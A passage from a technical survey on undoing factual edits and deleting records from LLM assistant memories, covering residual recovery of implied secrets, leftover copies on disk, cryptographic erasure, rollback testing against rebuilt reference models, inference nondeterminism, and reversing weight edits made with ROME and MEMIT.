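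Scoring can also hide a leak. The first scores for two of the models were zero. In a later test with the same answer format, the scores were again zero, but 77 and 78 of the 104 replies in one set contained the code. The scoring program had looked for it in the wrong field.

### Facts that other records imply

It may also be possible to infer a deleted fact from records that neither state it nor were derived from it. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 456 invented secrets in 15 conversations of about 2,900 messages each. One or more messages state each secret openly, and about eight others support it without stating it. No single supporting message reveals the secret, but about 16 small combinations of them do.

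In one conversation, the user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Other messages show that the company hired the firm, that a certain woman owns it, that she is married to a certain man, and that he is the chief financial officer. Two messages support each link. Deleting both messages for any one link would break the chain without removing everything related to the secret. On average, three well-chosen deletions are enough.

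The researchers measured the result in two ways, using multiple-choice questions that the model could decline to answer. Native recovery is the share of secrets that the model gets right when the assistant's own search supplies the records. Residual recovery is the share it gets right when the researchers give it every surviving record that comes from the secret's original statement or its supporting messages. They tested five kinds of memory with four models:

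| What the system deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The messages stating the secret, and everything written from them | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages the search ranked closest to the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The same, plus ten messages that a model chose from the search's top 20 | 4–33% | 39–76% |

Residual recovery is higher because the system uses the same search program to find messages to delete and to answer later questions. The supporting messages it misses during deletion are hard for it to find, so it often misses them again when someone asks about the secret. In one setup, the assistant answered 10% of questions after the last kind of deletion, but the model could answer 44% when given the surviving records. About three quarters of what was still recoverable did not show up in the assistant's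 own answers.

Residual recovery measures what the store still contains, not the chance that someone will discover the secret. The researchers picked the relevant records out of thousands for the model, while an outsider would have to find them. The measure matters most if someone might later obtain a copy of the store or search it with a better program.

Deleting more messages from the same search results hardly helped. In a closer look at 144 secrets, using one model and a store of plain messages, deleting ten of the top 20 results left 52% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting all 20 left 51% recoverable and removed about ten more unrelated messages per secret. Letting the model choose its ten from the top 60 left 40% recoverable and removed slightly fewer unrelated messages than choosing from 20. Widening the search is a better first step than deleting more results. In the example of the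 chief financial officer's wife, the top 20 included only one of the two supporting messages for each of two links, so deleting them left the chain intact. The model deleted both messages for one link only when it had 50 candidates.

### Copies left on disk

A deletion can also leave copies of the edit in files the assistant never searches. These copies don't change its answers, but they matter if the edit was confidential.

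Many vector databases only mark a vector as deleted, because removing it would disrupt the network of links they use for searching. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors almost unchanged by reading its index file directly. The index they tested from another system, FAISS, has no delete function. They could not read the file from a third database, Weaviate, but it grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors were still there but doesn't prove it.

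A model called Vec2Text can partly turn a vector back into text. From the deleted vectors of 98 biographies, it recovered about 26% of people's names and 46% of places. To check that this information came from the deleted records, the researchers looked at 50 whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. Vec2Text recovered a name or place from nine of them. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the risk depends on how closely the text resembles the model's training data. Vec2Text reconstructed text as easily from the vectors in a backup as from those in the current file.

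Deleted text can survive in a database's free pages, the parts of the file available for reuse. Ameur and colleagues used ordinary deletion to remove 35 secrets from SQLite, a common database program, and found all 35 still in the raw files.

They also found that mem0, an open-source memory program for assistants, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In a small test, they asked mem0 to delete every memory about two topics. Afterwards, no active memory contained the three secrets, but all three were still in its files. In a longer test, mem0 deleted 20 memories, and its history table still contained six secrets.

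*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory called Kumiho that keeps every old version for auditing but leaves withdrawn ones out of normal searches. An operator who needs to erase an edit must also remove it from this kind of history.

### Deleting everything written from a record

To remove summaries and other derived records, a system has to know what the model read when it wrote them. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which messages were in the prompt for each reply. It stores these links as a graph and, when a user deletes a message, follows them forward. If D(m) is the set of messages to delete along with message m, then

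D(m) = {m} ∪ D(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its prompt

In Ohrimenko's main example, the user begins a conversation by mentioning that they live in Paris and later asks DeLLM to delete that message:

| Message | Writer | Earlier messages in the prompt | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | – | Yes |
| 2 | Model | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | User | – | No |
| 4 | Model | 1, 3 | Yes |
| 5 | User | – | No |
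| 6 | Model | 5 | No |
| 7 | User | – | No |
| 8 | Model | 1, 7 | Yes |

A search for "Paris" would have missed messages 4 and 8 because they don't contain the city's name, but a reader could still work out the city from them.

This works only if the prompts are small. Most assistants include the previous exchange in every prompt, which links each reply to the one before it, so deleting an early message would also delete every later reply. DeLLM instead gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question.

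Even before anyone deleted anything, the smaller prompt lowered accuracy on one set of conversations by five to seven percentage points compared with giving the model all the text. On a collection of 440 longer facts, it raised accuracy by two to 21 points, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to process.

In a test with 100 invented people, DeLLM correctly answered 2.5% of questions about deleted facts, close to the 1% to 2% that a model with no memory got by guessing. It still correctly answered every question about the other facts. But the test was easy because the user sent one fact at a time and asked for the deletion before asking any questions, so few later messages depended on the deleted fact.

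Ameur and colleagues measured the cost in a memory where the model reads old summaries when it writes new ones. They treated everything in the prompt as a source of the new record. If a record depends on f conversation turns and users delete a random share p of all turns, the chance that the record survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If users delete 1% of the turns, a record based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 turns has a 37% chance.

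Many of the summaries depended on more than 100 turns, through older summaries that the model had read. With the larger Qwen model, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73% of all derived records. The F1 score for the assistant's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8, even though the researchers asked only about facts that nobody had deleted.

The researchers found two ways to reduce the loss. One was to have the model write new summaries from the remaining turns, which took 19 minutes for 169 sessions and brought the score back to 27.9. The other was to have the model write facts from only four turns at a time, without reading older summaries. Deleting 1% of the turns then erased 3.8% of the derived records, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. The shorter excerpts also gave better answers before any deletion, so the second method seems better when users are likely to request deletions.

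A system could also delete fewer records by guessing which texts the model used. When Ameur and colleagues counted only the three texts most similar to each new record as its sources, they erased far fewer records, but some summaries that mentioned the deleted topic survived because their real source was not among the three.

Even a complete graph covers only what the model wrote. Saleh and colleagues deleted every summary linked to a secret, rebuilt the summaries from the remaining messages, and recovered nothing afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also deleted everything written from the messages that stated a secret, but recovery was still 85% to 99%. In Saleh's test, the only remaining copy of the secret was in the summary, whereas in Zhang's the user had written other messages that implied it. Ohrimenko points out the same gap in DeLLM. If a user says that they live in Paris and later that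 they run beside the Seine, the graph does not link the two messages.

Nguyen and colleagues say it is still an open question how reliably existing personal memory systems carry a record's deletion through to the records that depend on the deleted one.

### Destroying the encryption key

Deleting the derived records still leaves their text in free database pages and backups. Cryptographic erasure makes these copies unreadable by storing the records encrypted and later destroying the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues did this for 500 deleted vectors in 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text then recovered nothing from them.

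But a separate key for each record does nothing about summaries, since a summary has its own key. LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, makes the key of each derived record depend on the keys of its sources:

k_summary = H(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ, r)

Here k₁ to kₙ are the keys of every text that was in the prompt when the model wrote the summary, r is a secret number for the summary, and H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one of the source keys no longer exists, nobody can compute the summary's key or the key of anything the model later wrote from that summary, and the system does not have to find the copies.

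LinEra also has to destroy one source key without losing the rest, so it arranges the keys as a tree. Suppose there is room for eight records, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. A one-way function derives two numbers from a secret number at the top, one for records whose numbers begin with 0 and one for those whose numbers begin with 1. Each of these produces two more, and so on down to a key for each record. Because the function is one-way, each number can be used to compute those below it but not those above it.

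To erase record 101, LinEra keeps the numbers for 0, 11 and 100 and destroys the ones above them. The three numbers still produce the keys of the other seven records, but nothing that remains can produce the key for 101. The real tree has room for over four billion records, and each deletion adds about a kilobyte to what the system has to store.

Ameur and colleagues compared several methods by deleting 35 secrets and then giving an attacker every file and all current keys:

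| Method | Secrets at least partly exposed | Records erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| One key per record | 22 | 35 |
| One key per group of sessions | 22 | 35 |
| LinEra, counting the three most similar texts as sources | 3 | 56 |
| LinEra, counting everything in the prompt as a source | 0 | 526 |

The count of exposed secrets includes cases where a remaining summary revealed only the topic, such as that the user had a new door code. With one key per record, the attacker could read the exact secret in 14 of the 22 cases.

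The last row also shows the drawback of removing messages completely. To remove 35 messages, LinEra erased 491 derived records, about half of the total. When the researchers added LinEra to mem0, only 3 of 130 memories survived the deletion of several messages, because mem0 shows the model the last ten messages each time it writes to memory.

The protection also depends on the old key being gone everywhere. LinEra's guarantee covers only an attacker who gets the keys as they are after the deletion, so a backup of the earlier master key would make everything readable again. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that a key deleted from an ordinary SQLite database can remain in a free page, just like any other text, and they recommend keeping keys in separate secure hardware. Destroying a key can't be reversed, so an operator who erases the wrong edit has to enter it again from another source.

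### How much of this applies to factual corrections

These experiments mostly concern private facts in assistants that build a memory from conversations. A store of factual corrections may be much simpler. If people write all the records and the assistant only reads them, there are no summaries to find, and the operator can delete the Okafor edit by its identifier without interpreting a vague request.

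Implied facts are still a problem, though a smaller one. After the main edit is removed, an edit about Okafor's signature on the banknotes would still reveal the governor's name. The operator can probably find such edits more reliably through the sources listed in the edit log than through a similarity search. If the assistant keeps notes, the operator also has to deal with any records derived from the edit while it was active.

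If the name was confidential, the copies on disk must also be erased. Cryptographic erasure destroys much less other data here than in a conversational memory, because destroying an edit's key erases only that edit if no other record depends on it.

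## Checking that a rollback worked

If an operator deletes the Okafor entry, asks one question and gets "Lind", that is weak evidence that the rollback worked. The edit may still affect answers to other wordings of the question, and the deletion may have damaged other edits. A better check is to ask the model four groups of questions and compare its answers with a reference model's.

The operator can compare the rolled-back model with three references. The first is the base model, which lacks even the edits that should stay. The second is the edited model from just before the removal, which still has the edit that should go. The third is a model rebuilt from the edit log with every edit except the removed one.

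| Questions | Example | Compare with | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed edit and its paraphrases | "The central bank is run by whom?" | Base model, or the rebuilt model if an earlier edit covered the same matter | "Lind" returns |
| The remaining edits | "Who is the deputy governor?" | Edited model just before removal, or the rebuilt model if edits interact | "Brandt" stays |
| Questions close to the removed edit | "Who governs the central prison?" | Rebuilt model | Misfires stop, and no other entry takes over wrongly |
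| Unrelated questions | "What is the capital of Peru?" | Edited model just before removal | Nothing changes |

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, test the reversal of weight edits against the simpler references: the original model for the reversed facts and the edited model for the remaining edits.

### Why a rebuilt model is the best reference

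Those simpler comparisons can fail when edits interact. In the earlier codebook example, edit B changed the rate-setting committee's chair from "Okafor" to "Varga", and deleting entry B left "Lind" when a correct rollback would have restored "Okafor". Each reference judges these two results differently:

| Reference | Its answer | Verdict on "Lind" (faulty rollback) | Verdict on "Okafor" (correct rollback) |
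|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Lind | Pass | Fail |
| Edited model just before removal | Varga | Fail | Fail |
| Rebuilt model | Okafor | Fail | Pass |

Only the rebuilt model gives the right verdict both times.

An operator who has a copy of the store from just before the unwanted edit can start from that copy and replay only the later edits. If the unwanted edit was number 1,350 of 1,392, that means replaying 42 edits. Similarly, Yao and colleagues prove that reloading an agent's state from just before an item arrived, then replaying the rest of the session without that item, gives exactly the state of an agent that never saw it. The proof assumes that the model's arithmetic is repeatable and that outside tools return the same results as before. In their main test, this method recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for replaying whole sessions.

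The rebuilt model can also be wrong if the log omits an edit. In a store like SoLA's, where entries never change, the rebuilt store is the old store minus one entry, so the operator can compare the two directly before asking the model any questions.

### Choosing the questions

The test questions for the removed edit should include both the exact wording in the log and rewordings of it. Jiang and colleagues tuned their reversal on rewordings, then tested it on the original wordings to check whether it worked only on the phrasings it was tuned on. This group should exclude questions to which the edited model and the reference already gave the same answer, since those would pass even if the edit were still in place.

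Assistants that keep notes also need to be tested with indirect questions. Yao and colleagues told agents to forget an item and then gave them a task. In one of three test suites, the agents never revealed the item, but only because the task did not call for it. When the researchers asked the agents six kinds of question, including "what were you told to forget?", at least one kind got the agent to reveal the item in every episode.

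An item can also influence an agent that never mentions it. In another of their tests, a user withdrew a preference against one of two similar providers. After ordinary deletion of the stored preference, the agent still avoided that provider every time, without stating the reason. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the same provider 32% of the time. A successful rollback would therefore have reduced the rate to 32%, a target the researchers could learn only by running the agent that had never seen the preference.

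Running the reference can also expose a faulty scoring method. Yao and colleagues tried using a language model to judge whether answers leaked the item, but it flagged leaks in 34% of answers from agents that had never seen the item, so they stopped using the judge.

The operator can find close questions by searching the firing log for any that matched the removed entry or came near its radius. For unrelated questions, a random sample of ordinary traffic works best.

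### Measuring the difference

A rollback should remove the edited answer and restore the original, and a test should count these separately. If the model's output after the rollback names Brandt as governor of the central bank, the edited answer is gone but the original has not returned. In the iReVa test described earlier, the two counts differed by about five percentage points.

Next-token agreement is the share of questions for which two models rank the same token first. It is quick to compute, but different names can begin with the same token, so two models can agree on the first token and still give different answers. Jiang and colleagues found that, on one dataset, their edited and unedited models chose the same first token at most 7% of the time. When they made the edited model start with the unedited model's first token, 37% to 57% of the next few tokens agreed. They conclude that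 a reversal method can concentrate on the first token. That may be enough for training, but around half of the later tokens still differed, so a check should also compare complete answers.

KL divergence compares all the probabilities, not just the top choice. If P is the reference's distribution over possible next tokens and Q is the rolled-back model's, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

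The sum runs over every token x. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For a small example, treat each name as one token and group all other tokens together:

| Model | Lind | Okafor | Other | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Nearly exact rollback | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Partial rollback | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
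| No rollback | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 2.66 |

For the partial rollback, the calculation is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) = 0.365 − 0.097 + 0 ≈ 0.27

This model passes the next-token test because "Lind" is still its most likely answer. But if the system samples its words at random, it will output "Okafor" about a third of the time.

A low average divergence can hide a failure on a single question. If 99 questions have a divergence of zero and one has 2.66, the average is 0.027. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests of small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the change in overall accuracy suggested, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A rollback report should therefore list the questions whose divergence exceeded the limit.

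### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a rollback method fails in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n randomly drawn cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

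All four deletions in SoLA's table succeeded, but a method that fails about half the time could also produce that result. The researchers kept only one edit, so the table provides almost no evidence about whether deletions damage other edits. Even these conclusions are too generous, because they assume that the edits were a random sample. Luo and colleagues call the test an "illustrative experiment" and use its rows to show how rollback works.

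To test a rollback method, an operator could copy the store, delete 300 randomly chosen edits one at a time, and restore the store from the copy after each deletion. Each edit counts as one case, however many paraphrases the operator tries, because paraphrases of one edit tend to succeed or fail together. If no deletion fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.0%. One failure would raise it to about 1.6%.

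Counting repeated samples from the same case as independent can make the upper bound on the mismatch rate too low. When Yao and colleagues used matching random seeds, their method reproduced the reference token for token in all 450 draws. If the draws were independent, the bound would be 0.7%. But they appear to be five draws from each of about 90 episodes, and 90 cases give a bound of 3.3%.

After a single rollback, the operator may be able to test every remaining edit, which avoids sampling error for those exact questions. Nearby and unrelated questions still need sampling, and the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of question sampled. Finding no failures in ordinary traffic therefore gives little assurance that the system would withstand someone trying to extract the old answer.

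### Why an unchanged model can give different answers

Even a perfect rollback may not reproduce the reference's output exactly. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. Although the model always output its most likely token, it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

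The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server usually processes several users' questions together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that suits the batch size. The same question may therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying order to the scheduling of parallel calculations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, pointing out that repeating the same calculation with the same batch size gives identical results.

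An experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports the batch-size explanation. A small Qwen model processed the same texts twice, one text at a time, and its preferred token never changed in 32,640 predictions. When the model processed the texts in batches of 32, the preferred token changed 62 times, always where the scores of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart.

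Tiny errors can change the output word when two words have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated prompts 50 times alongside different questions and found that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more.

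Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can diverge. Khatri changed only the batch size while running three models in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The first token differed in 2.1% of cases and the twentieth in 25%. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the 5,610 cases per model diverged. Long answers are therefore a poor basis for exact comparison unless the operator controls the arithmetic.

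Rounding can also affect whether an entry matches. In Khatri's bfloat16 tests, changing the batch size typically moved a model's internal vectors by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. If a system measures Euclidean distance between vectors much longer than 1, this noise could exceed a matching threshold as small as SoLA's 0.01 and keep an edit from being applied to the question it was written for. The operator might mistake that for damage from the rollback, so the test should also record the matching distances.

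### Setting a tolerance

The simplest solution is to remove the noise. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for serving models.

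*DiFR* (2025) points out that a checker using such software on fixed hardware can rerun the model and require exactly equal output. This suits external edits because the weights never changed, so a question that matches no entry should get exactly the base model's output. Both runs need the same type of chip, however. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the Thinking Machines software can still give different results on different chip designs.

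If exact repetition isn't practical, the operator can measure the noise by comparing the base model with itself. The operator first runs it twice under identical conditions. If the results differ, something other than batch size is varying. The operator then varies the batch size as the live service would and records the KL divergence for each question. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use the 99.9th percentile of the noise as their measure, though they apply it to the gap between the top two tokens' scores.

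Suppose 99.9% of these comparisons have a divergence below 0.002, so the operator uses that as the limit. In the example above, the nearly exact rollback would pass with 0.001 and the partial rollback would fail with 0.27. About two questions in 2,000 should exceed the limit by chance. If 40 do, the rollback has probably left something behind or damaged something else. The operator should rerun the flagged questions in 32-bit arithmetic, which will remove most rounding differences but not true failures.

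The operator should set the noise limit before testing the rollback and use the same hardware, number format and question lengths for both. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no noise at any tested batch size when texts were 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, about 54% of predictions showed some noise with batches of 8 or 16, but none did with batches of 32. A limit based on the 512-token texts would have been zero, so harmless rounding at 384 tokens would have looked like a failed rollback. Using a limit from someone else's system is also risky because results differ between studies. Fu and colleagues found that noise grew with batch size, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost no effect on the typical size of the noise.

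If the service samples words at random, the operator can use the same approach with repeated answers. Yao and colleagues measured how much the reference's answers varied among themselves, then checked whether the answers after rollback differed from them by more than that. They detected no such difference. The test did detect one after a cruder method that removed the item's text and rebuilt the session, so it had some statistical power. But as they acknowledge, failing to detect a difference does not prove that two models are equivalent. To show equivalence, the operator would have to choose an acceptable difference in advance, such as two percentage points, and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

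### Copies that the answers do not reveal

A model could pass all these tests while the name "Okafor" remained in a backup, a history table or an adapter that no key activates. The assistant doesn't read these copies when it answers, so asking more questions or tightening the tolerance would not reveal them.

A clean result covers only the conditions tested, even for information that the assistant can read. For example, Saleh and colleagues recovered split codes in one experiment but not in another. If the edit was confidential, the operator also has to search the files and backups directly.

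## Undoing edits that were written into the weights

Corrections written into a model's weights have no separate entry to delete. An operator can undo them by restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights or by subtracting saved copies of the updates. Without either, the operator has to infer the changes from the altered weights.

### Restoring a copy or subtracting an update

Restoring a saved copy of the model brings back the earlier version exactly, but it also removes every edit made since that copy was saved. Restoring an old snapshot of an agent's memory has the same drawback.

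Saving each update avoids that and takes little space. In GPT2-XL, the matrix that ROME edits has about 10 million numbers. A ROME update is one column multiplied by one row, so it can be stored as 8,000 numbers.

Suppose an operator makes ten edits and saves the updates:

W₁₀ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀

Subtracting Δ₃ leaves W₀ and the other nine updates, exact except for rounding. But, as noted earlier, the later updates can depend on Δ₃.

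For example, suppose the matrix has one row, so its output is a single number, and the row is (0, 0) after edit 2. Edit 3 has the question vector (1, 0), edit 4 has (0.6, 0.8), and both should produce an output of 1. Δ₃ is (1, 0) by the simple update rule given at the start. The matrix then already returns 0.6 for edit 4's question, so edit 4 adds only the missing 0.4, and Δ₄ is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32).

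| State of the matrix | Row | Output for edit 3's question | Output for edit 4's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both edits | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| After subtracting Δ₃ | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| If nobody had made edit 3 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The subtraction removes edit 3 but also breaks edit 4, which depended on edit 3 for more than half of its output. If the two vectors were perpendicular, the last two rows of the table would have the same output for edit 4. Real editors such as ROME and MEMIT add another dependence, because they find the desired output vector by running 20 or more training steps through the whole model, including any edits it already contains.

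As with a codebook, it is more reliable to restore the copy from before edit 3 and replay edits 4 to 10.

In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) used image classifiers to work out when subtraction is enough. A formula gives each classifier's weights from two sums over the training images. To remove an image, the software subtracts its terms from those sums and solves the formula again, which gives the same weights as retraining without that image.

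The researchers then added a stage in which the classifier labels 44,000 more images in three rounds and learns from its own labels. Removing one image can change some of those labels, which changes the next round. On one kind of classifier, hundreds of labels changed per round, so subtraction alone would have left many out-of-date labels in the sums. The software therefore saves each label's lead in score over the runner-up. After a deletion, it calculates how far the scores could have moved and rechecks only the images whose lead was smaller than that. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding.

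A weight editor could borrow the idea by saving what each update depended on and recomputing only the updates that a removal affects. This would be easy with the simple rule above, but harder with ROME or MEMIT because of their training steps.

### OneEdit's cache of updates

OneEdit subtracts saved updates automatically. It records each edited fact in a knowledge graph as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "central bank, governor, Okafor", and keeps the matching update in a cache. When someone enters Mensah as governor, the system finds that the graph already has a different object for the same subject and relation. It then subtracts the Okafor update, makes the Mensah edit and corrects the graph.

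Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because overwriting the same fact several times leaves traces of the old answers in the weights. Subtraction keeps the weights from ever holding more than one edit of a given fact. The cache also saves computing resources. Common editors need at least 30 gigabytes of graphics memory to edit a model with 7 billion parameters, while adding or subtracting a stored update needs much less.

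According to the paper, this lets the system "perfectly eliminate any previous edits". The subtraction is exact, but it can weaken other edits made between the Okafor and Mensah edits, as in the table above. If Mensah's appointment turns out to be wrong, adding the Okafor update back from the cache can cause the same problem, because the rest of the matrix may have changed in the meantime.

OneEdit also edits related facts from the graph, eight in one set of experiments, to help the model answer connected questions. To undo the original edit fully, the operator has to find and subtract those updates too.

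### Editing back to the old answer

An operator who recorded only the old answer can restore it with a second edit. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, using facts from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits. For example, they changed the model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English and then back. They reset the model after each test, so there were no later edits that the second edit could have damaged.

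They counted a rollback as successful if the model gave the original answer a higher probability than the false one. They also asked about neighbouring facts, such as the native languages of other French people. FT-L, the third editor in the table, is ordinary training restricted to one layer.

| Editor and model | Original answer preferred after rollback | Same, for rewordings | Neighbours correct after edit | Neighbours correct after rollback |
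|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.9% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 98.9% | 96.2% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 100% | 99.5% | 10.2% | 99.3% |

Rollback nearly always restores the edited fact, but it is less clear that it restores neighbouring facts. All three GPT-J rows began with the same unedited model, but after rollback its scores on neighbouring facts were about 84% with two editors and 99% with the third, so they can't all match the original score. The likely reason is that the neighbours share the original answer. Training the model to say "French" again also pushes it towards "French" for similar people, which raises the score without restoring the earlier model. The paper's results tables list only the edited and reverted models, so they don't show how far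 each one ended up from the original.

Undoing an edit with a second edit also disturbs the model again. With FT-L, median perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 2.1% above its original level after the edit and 7.9% above it after the rollback.

ROME caused the model to collapse in 0.4% of cases, while MEMIT caused no collapses. The same four facts, about twin cities and the locations of places, caused the collapses in both models. Editing the facts back did not repair the damage. After an edit to Chicago's twin city, perplexity averaged about 1.4 million, and the rollback reduced it only to about 75,000. After an edit to the location of a place called Arthur, the rollback raised perplexity from about 28,000 to 18 million. Restoring a saved copy of the weights would have fixed all four cases.

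Caddeo and colleagues conclude that editing back restores the preference for the original fact but not all of the model's earlier behaviour.

### Finding the edited answer in the weights

Someone might download an open model, plant a false fact and publish the result under a trustworthy name. People who use it would have no log, no saved updates and perhaps no idea that it had been edited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies what those users could still do. Its lead researchers also led the work on cancelling hidden edits in prompts.

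Their tracing method trains a model to recover an edit from the altered matrix. The researchers first made several hundred edits, one at a time, and saved the altered matrix from each. They then inserted one of the saved matrices into the model, gave it a fixed, meaningless input of five new tokens, and trained another part of the model to output that edit's answer. They repeated this with 600 matrices. Because the input never changed, the model could get the answer only from the matrix.

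The method correctly identified the new answer for 99% of edits left out of training in GPT2-XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. Its accuracy was still between 87% and nearly 100% when the edits concerned kinds of fact that were absent from training. The researchers think it works because editing makes the new answer far too prominent in the weights.

The researchers made the practice edits on the original model. This is a practical obstacle because anyone who has the original can use it instead of the altered one.

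The method also recovers only the answer. For the central bank edit, it might output "Okafor" but not the question the edit concerned. A separate classifier used the altered matrix to identify the kind of fact from 30 possibilities, and was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL but only 27% for Llama 3.

Results also depend on the editing method. Accuracy was 91% on Qwen2.5 and 66% on Mistral-7B for edits made with MEMIT, but below 3% for edits made with AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that should not affect other stored knowledge.

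If an edit was confidential, this kind of tracing is a risk. Someone with no access to the log could recover Okafor's name from a forgotten backup of the edited weights. A cache of saved updates records the edit even more directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar leak with their exact deletions. An attacker who saw only the new model learned nothing about the deleted images, but one who compared the old and new models could identify them with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98. The operator therefore has to choose between keeping old weights for rollback and destroying them for secrecy.

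### Removing the largest components

To reverse an edit without records, Youssef and colleagues use a standard way of taking a matrix apart, called singular value decomposition. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each a column multiplied by a row:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of each piece, in decreasing order. A ROME update is also a column multiplied by a row, and it is strong, so it may be among the first pieces. The method drops the first k pieces and keeps the rest.

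In GPT2-XL, the first piece was almost identical to the update, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, no single piece had a similarity above 0.37, which suggests that the edit was spread over several. The researchers tested 310 edits per model, one at a time, and checked whether the model's next token was the same as before the edit:

| Model | Original token returned, k = 1 | Original token returned, best k | Edited answer still given at best k |
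|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (k = 14) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% (k = 15) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% (k = 13) | 26% |

Someone without the original answers could not tell which k was best, but for these edits k = 15 was within about one percentage point of the best result for every model.

In many of the failures, the edited answer went away but the original did not return. For example, Llama 3 originally gave the musician Doug Paisley's country of citizenship as Canada. The researchers edited the answer to Belgium, and after the reversal it became the United States. Dropping pieces also removes part of the original matrix, which may explain errors like this. The loss does not seem to harm the model broadly, since with k = 15, Llama 3 did as well on six language tasks as it had with the edit in place.

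Other editors are harder to reverse. With MEMIT, the researchers recovered at most 55% of the original tokens on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral-7B. With AlphaEdit, they recovered 64% on Llama 3, but only by dropping 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 pieces, a number nobody would choose without already knowing the original answers.

The method also removes every edit it can, good or bad, so an operator who wanted to remove only the Okafor edit would lose the other corrections too. In models with up to 1,000 edits made together, the method recovered between 47% and 81% of the original tokens, depending on the editor and model.

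### Reversing some edits and keeping others

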